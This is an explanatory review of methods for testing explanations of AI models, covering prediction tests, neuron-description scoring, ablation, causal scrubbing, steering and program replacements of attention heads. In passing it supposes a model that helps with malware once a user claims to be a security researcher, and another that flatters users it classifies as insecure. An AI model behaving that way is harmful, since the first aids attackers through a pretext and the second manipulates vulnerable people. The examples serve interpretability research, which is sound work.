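A model's own reasoning is always the most useful for predicting its behavior, but the best substitute comes within about one point each time. On average, another model's reasoning provides around nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the 24-point gain for Llama does not come from knowledge of Llama. Substituting another model's reasoning is an easy control to run, and any study that uses a model's reasoning to predict its behavior could include it.

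Hong and Roth also tried the teacher-student measure. They trained a smaller Qwen model to imitate each target's answers, with or without also learning to produce the explanations. None of the template explanations, including those that had helped the judge, changed the student's agreement with any of the three targets by more than about a point. The "most important sentence" template had added 16.9 points to the judge's predictions of Llama, but it reduced the student's agreement with Llama by 1.0 point. Chains of thought still raised agreement, by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

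The researchers conclude that a judge can use an explanation immediately, whereas a student has to learn something lasting from it. The judge's prompt lacked the passage, which suggests a simpler reason. The student always had the passage, so a quoted sentence gave it no new facts and could only teach it which sentences the target relied on. Running the judge again with the passage in its prompt would show how much of the disagreement this explains.

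### People as predictors

Language models are convenient judges, but they benefit much more from explanations than people do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions related to one it had already answered. With its explanation of that answer, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

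In the same study, the weaker of the two language-model judges gained about 31 points and the stronger gained about 15, averaged over more questions and explaining models. Some of this may reflect a greater willingness to answer. The weaker judge started at only 40.5% on one set of questions, which is below chance, presumably because it could decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's prediction matched a person's only about 60% of the time, so its gains don't reliably indicate what people would learn.

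The participants' comments help explain why they gained so little. They did well when an explanation contained a criterion that applied directly to the new question, but had to guess when the question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One participant abandoned a correct prediction after reasoning that GPT-4 would consider police officers to be in danger because it had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

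The earlier *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) found no benefit even for a very simple model. In the study, 173 people predicted whether a classifier would label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One classifier was linear, meaning it only adds up a weight for each word in the review. Participants who saw these weights as highlights during training predicted its labels correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who saw no highlights and 50% for guessing.

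Participants also edited each review to make the classifier less confident in its verdict, and their edits showed learning that was not evident from their predictions. For a second classifier, based on BERT, some participants saw highlights and lists of telltale words, both taken from a linear model trained to imitate the BERT classifier. These participants predicted verdicts no better than the control group, but in later rounds without these aids they reversed the verdict on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for the control group. Someone who knows a few words that push a verdict toward "fake" can use them to change it, but predicting the verdict requires weighing all the words in the review.

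People predict a model's output better when they have fewer attributes to weigh. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 335 people predicted how a model would classify wines, incomes or forests from five attributes each. Those who had trained with explanations generally predicted better than those who never had them, even after the explanations were removed. Accuracy was highest when bars on the screen showed how strongly each attribute pushed toward either class, but participants then mostly added up the bars, which comes close to reading off the answer. The results without the bars are better evidence that people had learned how the model works. Explanations that showed only each attribute's importance, not its direction, led to more varied strategies, and in about a quarter to a third of sessions people's choices looked as if they had ignored the explanation.

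In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Valerie Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a small model on the material that study participants would see. This checks in advance whether an explanation contains the information people would need to make the predictions. If the model can't make them, a study with people is probably not worth running.

### Predicting when a neuron responds

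Prediction tests also work for parts of a network. A neuron is a single number in a network's activations, and a description of one might be "responds to the names of cities". In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard way to score such descriptions, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a description.
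2. GPT-4 then gets only the description and new text, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

GPT-4 might use the description "names of cities" to predict activations of 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 for the words in "I moved to Paris in May". If the actual activations are 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 4, the correlation is about 0.80. It is below 1 because the neuron also responds to "May", which the description doesn't cover. Predicting 10 instead of 6 for "Paris" would not lower the score by itself, since correlation doesn't depend on overall scale.

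The choice of test text matters a great deal. If a neuron responds only to French cities, "names of cities" will look right on the excerpts that activate it most, but wrong on text about Tokyo. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats the prediction as a yes/no classification, for which one possible score is

overlap = cases where the concept is present and the neuron is active ÷ cases where either is true

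If a text names 1,000 cities and the neuron responds only to the 100 French ones, the overlap between the cities and the neuron's responses is only 0.1. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated description scores to how researchers set up the test.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Xupeng Chen, 2026) shows that some tests allow high scores without any description. OpenAI's published data for each neuron list the most strongly activating excerpts first. For 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the descriptions.

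Fuzzing, a newer test, shows a language model some text with certain tokens marked and asks whether those tokens fit a feature's description. Chen examined stored results for 500 features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each feature is a pattern that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracted from GPT-2's activations. The software usually cut the text so that the feature's strongest activation fell in the middle. The rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" was right 97.9% of the time, giving equal weight to true and false cases, while the language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and under a more cautious assumption the rule was right 88.0% of the time.

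The language models did not necessarily rely on the position of the mark, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it disagreed with the correct answer. But if a rule that ignores the description can pass the test, passing is weak evidence that the description is good. Chen also cut ordinary web text at random places and had a commercial model predict the activations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it was given the right descriptions, and 0.013 when it was given descriptions of other features. The mismatched descriptions served as a control, and the comparison shows that the right ones contained real information.

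Heap and colleagues, whom Chen cites, found that the usual scores were also good for features from networks with random weights. Huang and colleagues found that a description can predict a neuron's activations well but miss its effect on the network's output. *Circuit Insights* (2025) likewise notes that activation scores take little compute but miss many kinds of failure, and lists measures of a feature's effect on the output as an alternative.

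### Prediction compared with performance

A recipient may be able to predict a behavior but not produce it. For example, it may predict when the target will rhyme but be unable to write a couplet. It may also refuse to produce the behavior. Suppose an explanation is "this model helps with malware if the user claims to be a security researcher". A recipient trained to refuse harmful requests may not act this way, which would look like a failed transfer test, but it could still predict which requests the target will accept.

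Most prediction tests use yes/no questions or short answers because longer ones are hard to score. If the explanation is "this model's summaries focus on named people and places", thousands of different summaries would fit, and a correct prediction could look nothing like the target's text. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the recipient choose the target's real output from a set that includes fakes, but this tests only the differences that the fakes happen to include. Performance tests the whole response. When the recipient has to write the summary, the researcher can also see where the explanation is wrong about tone, length or anything else, including errors they had not thought to ask about.

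Neither kind of test protects against a description of something that merely accompanies the real cause. For example, a researcher might describe a neuron as responding to French text when it actually responds to accented letters. In a collection of English and French web pages, this description would predict quite well which pages activate the neuron. Testing it on another million such pages would make the score more precise but would not reveal the mistake. The description would fail on Spanish pages, or on French messages typed without accents.

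To show that an explanation names the wrong cause, researchers need cases in which the proposed cause and its rivals lead to different predictions. They can create these cases by editing inputs, but edits can produce nonsense. Mayne and colleagues used real records instead, after seeing that an earlier editing method produced medically inconsistent patients. But real records preserve the correlations that make a wrong explanation look right. If older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, an explanation that cites blood pressure will often correctly predict the output of a model that actually uses age. Pairs of patients who differ only in age would reveal the error, so reporting accuracy on such pairs separately would help.

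## Tests by ablation, steering and replacement with code

Editing an input changes everything the network computes from it. Researchers with access to the network's activations can instead leave the input alone and change one internal part. If an explanation is right about the cause, changing that part should change the behavior as the explanation predicts.

### Three ways to remove a part

A researcher who ablates a part has to put some other value in its place. There are three common choices:

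- **Zero ablation** sets the part's activation to zero.
- **Mean ablation** uses the part's average activation over many inputs.
- **Resampling ablation** uses the activation that the part had on another input, chosen at random.

Suppose part of a network has an activation of 11 on French text and 9 on English text, and the proposed explanation is that the rest of the network uses this activation to determine which language to write in. Setting the activation to zero removes the information about language, but it also removes a constant of about 10 that later layers have always received. The model may then produce gibberish. Its failure to answer in French seems to support the explanation, but the model fails at everything else too, because it has lost the constant, which the explanation doesn't cover.

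Mean ablation keeps the constant but sets the part to 10, a value it never has on real text. Resampling sets it to 9 or 11, both normal values, and removes only the connection to the text being processed. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling on these grounds. Researchers who call a part unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work equally well without it.

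Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, turn the results of such experiments into three scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the part ablated ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything except the part ablated ÷ normal performance

specificity = effect on the behavior ÷ total effect on this behavior and a set of control behaviors

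If zeroing the language part lowers performance by 40 points on French replies and by 40 points on each of three unrelated tasks, its specificity is 40 ÷ 160 = 25%. A part with no special connection to French would have the same specificity. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating random parts of the same size for comparison, since removing almost any part may do some harm.

### Backups that hide a part's role

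Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. Suppose a model has to name the person who received a gift, and it normally scores the right name 3 points higher than the wrong one. Part A supplies all 3 points. Part B supplies nothing while A is active but 2.5 points when A is ablated, so ablating A lowers the model's lead for the right name by only 0.5 points.

| Parts removed | Lead of the right name | Necessity |
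|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | |
| A | 2.5 | 17% |
| B | 3 | 0% |
| A and B | 0 | 100% |

Anyone who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither contributes much. B also has a sufficiency of 2.5 ÷ 3 = 83%, although it contributes nothing in the intact model.

Real networks behave similarly. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, a language model, increased another layer's effect. Researchers had already found such backups in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so backups can arise without it.

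*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation by comparing a part's direct effect with the loss from removing it. If a part directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's lead and removing it lowers the lead by only 0.2, other parts have made up the remaining 0.3. The loss can also be larger than the direct effect. If the lead fell by 0.8, later parts would have taken away another 0.3 because their input had changed. The paper calls this downstream breakage, another kind of damage that an explanation of the removed part need not predict.

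The word "backup" suggests a part that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found something different in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Instead of simply removing this signal, the researchers reduced it in steps and measured how much other parts contributed to the verdict:

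contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 at the midpoint between a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 when the neurons have the counterpart's values. The constant "own" is the part's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the signal.

Part B in the example could follow this formula with own = 2.5 and γ = −2.5. It would then contribute 0 at full signal, 1.25 at half signal and 2.5 at no signal. An emergency switch would contribute nothing until the signal fell below some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three signal strengths that predicted the contributions at two other strengths with a median error of 9% of each part's range. They examined 81 parts, of which 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Parts with a negative γ are counterweights that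 oppose the main signal even in the intact model. Weakening the signal also weakens their opposition, which looks like repair. The researchers chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be rarer elsewhere.

The same scale shows why the choice of ablation matters. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false counterpart. Setting the activation to 0 reverses the signal on the true statement (λ = −1) and changes nothing on the false one (λ = 1). Setting it to 2 removes the signal from both.

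### Causal scrubbing

An explanation usually describes several parts and how they depend on each other, so testing each part separately can miss errors in how they fit together. Causal scrubbing tests the whole explanation at once. It swaps every activation that could be swapped without harm if the explanation were correct, then checks whether the model still works.

Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Under a proposed explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing tests this explanation on the input (5, 6, 7) as follows.

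1. Replace A's activation with its activation on another input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. Do the same for B with an input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. Replace C's activation with its activation on any input at all.
4. Apply the same rule further back. A is supposed to use only the first number, so the other two numbers that reach A can come from any input.
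5. Run the rest of the network, compare the output with the correct answer, and repeat with many random choices.

If the explanation is right, the network should still answer correctly. If A also relies on the third number, the swaps scramble that information and performance falls.

The score is again a share of a gap, with the intact model's loss as 100% and the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers as 0%. Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small network that checks whether parentheses are balanced. According to the explanation, certain attention heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and another head checks that none closes too early. Adding claims about how the heads compute these things gave a score of 88% or 84%, depending on which heads the claims covered, and adding both sets of claims gave 72%.

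The second test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. The standard account of how a small network does this recovered only 35% of the network's performance. After the researchers added more routes by which information could reach the relevant heads, the revised account recovered 86%.

More detailed explanations tend to score lower because they allow more swaps. An explanation in which every activation matters exactly as it is would allow no swaps, so it would score 100% despite being uninformative. Scores are therefore comparable only between similarly specific explanations.

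Causal scrubbing can also pass wrong explanations. Like a prediction test, it can't distinguish a detector of French from a detector of accented letters if French and accented letters always occur together in the data. An explanation may also omit a part of the model that suppresses a rule of thumb where the rule doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, this part only hurts performance, so scrambling it can make the explanation look more complete than it is.

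Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later wrote that the results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris still considers the score the most reasonable available, but doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples. Another researcher replied that the method had confirmed explanations of small networks, including some that do modular arithmetic. Geiger (2025) treats causal scrubbing, activation swaps and steering as cases of one theory of causal abstraction.

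### Replacing Texas with California

Ablation shows what a model loses when a part is removed. Steering can test a more specific prediction, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) showed with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

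The researchers first trained a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude's network. It has 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept, and they traced which features led to the answer. The trace ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Because the stand-in only approximates Claude, they then tested this account in Claude itself:

- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that prepare Claude to name a capital. Claude then named the capitals of other states.
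- Inhibiting the features that prepare Claude to name a capital made it complete the sentence with something that was not a capital.
- Suppressing the Texas features and activating California features made Claude answer "Sacramento". The California features came from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas.

The last result is the most informative because "Sacramento" appears in neither the prompt nor the label "California", but is the expected answer if the features represent a state and a later step looks up its capital. The California features might still directly promote the word "Sacramento". One could test this by making the same swap in a sentence about the largest city in the state. If the features represent the state, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles.

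The swap doesn't show how much of Claude's ordinary answer comes from the Texas step. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut. They inhibit features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which goes beyond removing them and may overpower the shortcut. Some internal effects also match the trace by construction, so the researchers give most weight to changes in Claude's answers. They also chose this example from their successes, and the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

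### Causes that a model doesn't normally use

Steering with a vector can cause a behavior even if the model normally produces it in another way. Suppose a model flatters people it classifies as insecure. A researcher finds a vector that makes the model flatter everyone, but the vector works by promoting words such as "brilliant". Steering succeeds, but an explanation based on the vector would be wrong about why the model normally flatters people and whom it flatters.

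*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured this kind of mismatch by comparing the activations of models instructed to show a trait, such as sycophancy, with those of models steered toward it. A prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while common steering methods add the same vector at every token. If a prompt shifts the activations by 1 at one token and by 9 at the next, a constant shift of 5 matches the average but is too large at the first token and too small at the second.

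In a small Llama model, steering at a single layer moved that layer's activations further from those produced by prompting. The steered and prompted activations became more similar in later layers. Even prompts with the same meaning differed considerably in their effects on activations, so there may be no single normal pattern of activations to compare a vector's effects with.

To show that a model uses a direction, researchers can remove it while the behavior occurs naturally, as Blank and colleagues did with the prompted teachers in their work on subliminal learning.

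### Learned features compared with prompts

If a feature's label is right, activating the feature should make the labeled concept appear in the model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested this for features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from two of Google's Gemma models. It used 500 labels, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", at each of two layers per model. For comparison, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

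A judging model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the user's request, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give

3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5

and a rating of 0 on anything makes the overall score 0. This penalizes a model that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the question. The researchers chose the steering strength on one set of requests and scored the responses to another.

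They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The detection score in the table is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
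| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe, a direction trained to detect the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was far better at steering than any other method. The linear probe detected concepts nearly as well as any method but was the worst in the table at producing them. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

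A low steering score doesn't show whether the feature or its label is at fault. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabeled features by comparing when they were active with the topic tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts. With the best matches, steering did about as well on several forums as LoRA fine-tuning had in AxBench. So the original labels probably caused much of the poor result. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, which are unlikely to be typical, and prompting still did better. They consider feature steering a controlled form of damage to the model, useful for checking labels but less so in products.

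Heyman and Vandeputte have since beaten prompting on part of AxBench. Their method learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations in every layer, with a strength that varies from token to token. It scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, where prompting scored 0.731, and 1.120 on the larger one, where prompting scored 1.075. On the smaller model, the method made responses somewhat worse at addressing the request. Prompting still did better in many of their tests of formatting instructions.

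Whether steering works better than prompting matters to anyone who wants to control a model, but it reveals little about whether an explanation of the model is correct. A prompt about the Golden Gate Bridge works because the model already understands English, so its success isn't evidence about any feature. Steering with a feature directly tests what that feature does.

### Attention heads rewritten as programs

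A label such as "Texas" doesn't specify exactly what a part of the network computes. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) wrote explanations as Python programs, which are precise enough to run inside the network in place of the part they explain.

They studied attention heads, whose weights set how much each token draws on the others. For each token, a head's weights add up to 1. A program computes only these weights, and the network still determines what information the head takes from each token.

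1. Record a head's weights on simple stories from a collection called TinyStories.
2. Give a summary of the largest weights to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and ask for a Python function that computes the weights from the text alone. The function might put all the weight on the previous token, or use a grammar parser to find the noun that an adjective describes.
3. Run the function on example sentences, show the language model where it did best and worst, and ask for one revision. Keep whichever version does better on new sentences.
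4. After writing a program for every head, try the whole library on each head and keep the best match.

The final library has 1,664 programs for four models and cost about $150 to produce. The match between a program and a head is their overlap:

overlap = sum of the smaller of the two weights at each position ÷ sum of the larger

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a program puts all its weight on the first token. The smaller weight for each token is 0.7, 0 and 0, which adds up to 0.7. The larger weight for each is 1, 0.2 and 0.1, which adds up to 1.3. The overlap is 0.7 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 54%, although the program put 70% of the weight in the right place. By the same arithmetic, an overlap of 69% means that about 82% of the weight is in the right place.

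The best programs had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. These are decoder models, in which a head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. The programs fit BERT less well, perhaps because its heads can also draw on later tokens. An appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, along with a comparison between each head's best program and the one written for it:

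| Model | Program written for the head | Best program | Heads whose best program was written for another head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46% | 61% | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama | 28% | 67% | 99.9% |

The best explanation of a head therefore seldom came from studying that particular head. The language model proposed varied hypotheses, and much of the success came from comparing all of them with the data. This is a legitimate way to find an explanation, but a search through hundreds of programs can also find matches by chance, so the best-matching program needs to be tested on new text.

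High overlap can also be uninformative. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text and only occasionally attend elsewhere. A program that always chooses the first token will match such a head well but miss the occasions when the head may be doing something useful.

### What the replacements and their controls show

Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the programs inside the models in place of heads, starting with the best-matched ones, and measured perplexity, the model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%, which would take a perplexity of 10 to 11.6.

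One control replaced heads with programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that looks at the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000%, or from 10 to over 110, before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so the content of the programs matters. The categories overlap somewhat, so a few of the "wrong" programs may have resembled the right ones. If so, the increase understates the damage that wrong programs do.

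Deleting the heads is a stricter comparison than replacing them with wrong programs, which did more harm because a head that attends to the wrong tokens sends misleading information to later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the right programs did less harm than deletion at every level the researchers tested. In TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them, and the programs did less harm only when more heads were replaced. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the earliest heads mostly attend to the first token and contribute almost nothing the model needs.

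A replacement is easier to judge by the share of the gap it closes between the model with the heads deleted (0%) and the intact model (100%). Suppose deleting a set of heads raises perplexity by 40% and replacing them with programs raises it by 16%. The programs then close (40 − 16) ÷ 40 = 60% of the gap. For the first quarter of TinyLlama's heads, the programs close about 0% of the gap, however small the rise in perplexity.

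The same caution applies to the results on question answering. Models kept most of their accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions when programs replaced 30% to 40% of their heads. Hayes and colleagues conclude that programs can capture almost the entire role of that many heads. However, deleting heads preserved accuracy about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. If a model answers the questions equally well without a head, its accuracy after replacement is not evidence that the program has captured that head's role.

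Replacing a head with a program may work better than deleting it only because deletion removes a constant that later layers need, as with the part that distinguished French from English. A program that always attends to the first token could preserve this constant without describing anything else the head does. Two further controls would help test this. One gives each head its own average pattern of attention weights, and the other gives every head the same first-token program. If the chosen programs did clearly better than both, their details would explain the advantage.

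### Replacement as a transfer test

Replacing a head with code resembles a transfer test in which a computer running Python is the recipient. The computer gets the explanation and the text, but not the head's weights or activations, and has to do the head's job. Python doesn't fill gaps in the explanation with sensible guesses, as a language model can when it reads a description in English. A program that adds an "s" to each word would write "lifes", where InstructGPT wrote "lives". The programs can still use some outside knowledge, because they can call a grammar parser trained on data.

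However, replacement leaves the rest of the target network in place, which an ordinary transfer test would not allow. Later layers may compensate for a program's mistakes, as they do when a part is removed, so perplexity may rise only slightly even if the program is poor. Replacement also tests a head's role rather than the behavior of the whole model, so each program could work well while nobody understands what the heads accomplish together.

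Researchers can also edit code and predict the result, much as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and steered Claude with the difference. Suppose a program makes each pronoun attend to the nearest preceding name. Researchers could change it to attend to the name before that and check whether the model confuses the two people as predicted. If nothing changes, the head it replaces may not matter for pronouns, or another head may be doing the same job. Repeating the edit with the likely backup heads also replaced would help distinguish these possibilities.

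## What passing each test can establish about understanding

An explanation of an AI system can make up to four claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans in a city whose postcodes are the numbers from 100 to 299. The model approves everyone whose postcode begins with 1. An explanation might claim to show:

1. **What the model does.** It approved these 50 of the last 100 applicants and rejected the other 50.
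2. **What causes its decisions.** A different postcode would change the decision, and a different income would not.
3. **By what process.** The network reads the first digit of the postcode and ignores the other two.
4. **That someone now understands it**, such as a loan officer who has read the explanation.

A list of decisions can be correct even if it doesn't include their cause. An auditor can know the cause without knowing the process, and can put all of it in a report that the loan officer doesn't understand.

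### Five explanations of the same decisions

Postcode and income go together in this city. Of the 50 approved applicants, 45 have high incomes, and so do 5 of the 50 rejected ones. An analyst who hasn't thought of postcodes proposes that the model approves high incomes. This fits 45 of the approvals and 45 of the rejections. A recipient that guesses without any explanation agrees with the model on about 50 applicants, so the explanation closes

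(90 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 80%

of the gap. Now take 100 new applicants, 25 with each combination of postcode group and income level, so that income no longer gives any hint of the postcode. The explanation fits the 25 high earners the model approves and the 25 low earners it rejects. That is half, and the gap closed falls to zero.

Compare this explanation with four other texts:

- a list of the 50 approved names
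- the phrase "velvet ladder noon", which means nothing but happens to make this particular recipient copy the model's decisions
- "approves postcodes below 200", which fits every decision but describes the wrong process
- "approves postcodes that begin with 1", which is the true rule

The table shows the number of applicants, out of 100, for whom the recipient agrees with the loan model. Postcode and income are independent in the last three rows.

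| Test | High incomes | List of names | Meaningless phrase | Below 200 | Begins with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original applicants | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New applicants, same mix | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Postcode and income independent | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A person or an unrelated model as recipient | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Four-digit postcodes | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

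Three texts that explain the model badly or not at all get a perfect score when tested on the original applicants. The list fails with new applicants, because the recipient rejects everyone who isn't on it. The phrase still works with new applicants but fails when someone else reads it. "Below 200" passes every test that uses existing postcodes, because the numbers from 100 to 199 are exactly the ones that begin with 1. It fails only if the city adds a digit. Every postcode would then be above 200, so a recipient with this explanation would reject everyone, including applicants with postcodes that begin with 1, such as 1450.

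Ablation would also show that the income explanation is wrong. Suppose the model stores income because it also sets interest rates. If researchers overwrote the stored income with the average, the same 50 people would still get loans. Overwriting the stored postcode would disrupt the approvals, but this supports both postcode explanations equally. Ablation can't test the list or the phrase, because neither names a part of the model to ablate.

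### Why a match does not reveal the process

When a recipient behaves like the target, the text and the recipient's prior knowledge were together sufficient to produce that behavior on the tested inputs. The test uses only the target's outputs, so any other process with the same outputs would have led to the same score. For example, a child who carries the 1 can match Claude's sums even if Claude adds differently.

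The recipient's own knowledge can account for much of a good score. Suppose the explanation is "approves people who live north of the river", where all postcodes begin with 1 and no others do. A recipient that knows the city can tell from their postcodes which applicants live there, and will agree with the model on all 100. A recipient that doesn't know the city has to guess, and will agree on about 50. The explanation and the model are the same in both cases, so the score depends on the recipient as well as the explanation.

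Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. They place explanatory faithfulness at the middle of David Marr's three levels (1982): what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how hardware carries the algorithm out. An ordinary transfer test measures only behavioral faithfulness.

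Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a model can predict a phenomenon reliably without working the way the phenomenon works, and that a perfectly faithful explanation of the model doesn't change this. Even if the loan model predicted defaults very well, correctly identifying its postcode rule would not show why people default.

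### Many processes can fit the same network

Looking inside the network seems like the obvious remedy. In the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if both respond the same way when researchers replace their internal states with those from another input. Researchers made this kind of swap with Texas and California.

Several algorithms can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and kept it small enough to try every part of it. They found 85 sub-networks that each did the task perfectly alone, with an average of 535.8 ways to read each one as a combination of logic gates. That makes more than 45,000 candidate explanations, most of them incompatible with each other. They also tested two algorithms by swapping internal states, and both passed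 perfectly, so this test could not show which was correct. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of candidates, so toy networks with a single task may exaggerate the problem.

Passing this test shows less when researchers have freedom in how they describe the internal state. A concept rarely corresponds to one neuron, so they usually pass the activations through a function, called an alignment map, and swap parts of the result. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network implements every algorithm for the task it solves if any reversible map is allowed. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all, and the outputs after the swaps matched the proposed algorithm's 100% of the time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone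 can find the right map, and on a simpler task the match for one of their three algorithms never got much beyond 50%.

Restricting the maps to linear ones rules out this general result, but false explanations can still pass. The loan model's state is a pair (income, approval), where +1 means high income or approval and −1 means low income or rejection. Income has no influence on approval. A researcher may describe the same state, without losing information, by income and the difference between approval and income. A rejected low earner has the state (−1, −1), so the difference is 0. If the researcher copies in a high earner's income and leaves the difference at 0, approval in the original description becomes 0 + 1 = +1, and the model grants the loan.

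The model's decision does not depend on income, but the swap makes it look as if it does. Over all pairs of the original applicants, the swap results would match the income explanation 95% of the time, compared with 90% for ordinary decisions. Changing the income on the application form would reveal the error, because the model's decision would stay the same.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this in real models. With a simple linear map, they made it appear that a small language model chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is a man or a woman, although English has no such rule. They also found a more plausible feature, for carrying the 1, in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping it changed the tens digit of a sum as the school method predicts. But when they deleted the part of the activations that contained it, accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from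 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that backup routes could hide some of the damage. They conclude that an explanation has to match the network under intervention, but that a match is not enough.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that even contrived maps show a kind of implementation, because they give control over the network. But they argue that not every such implementation explains much, since people want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes are alike in the same way as two faces are. If the child has learned the general method, it should also work for arrows. An algorithm is more likely to carry over to new cases if it is encoded in the way the system works, which is one reason to prefer simple maps. In the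 loan case, four-digit postcodes are the new inputs, as arrows are for the child.

### Choosing between explanations that fit

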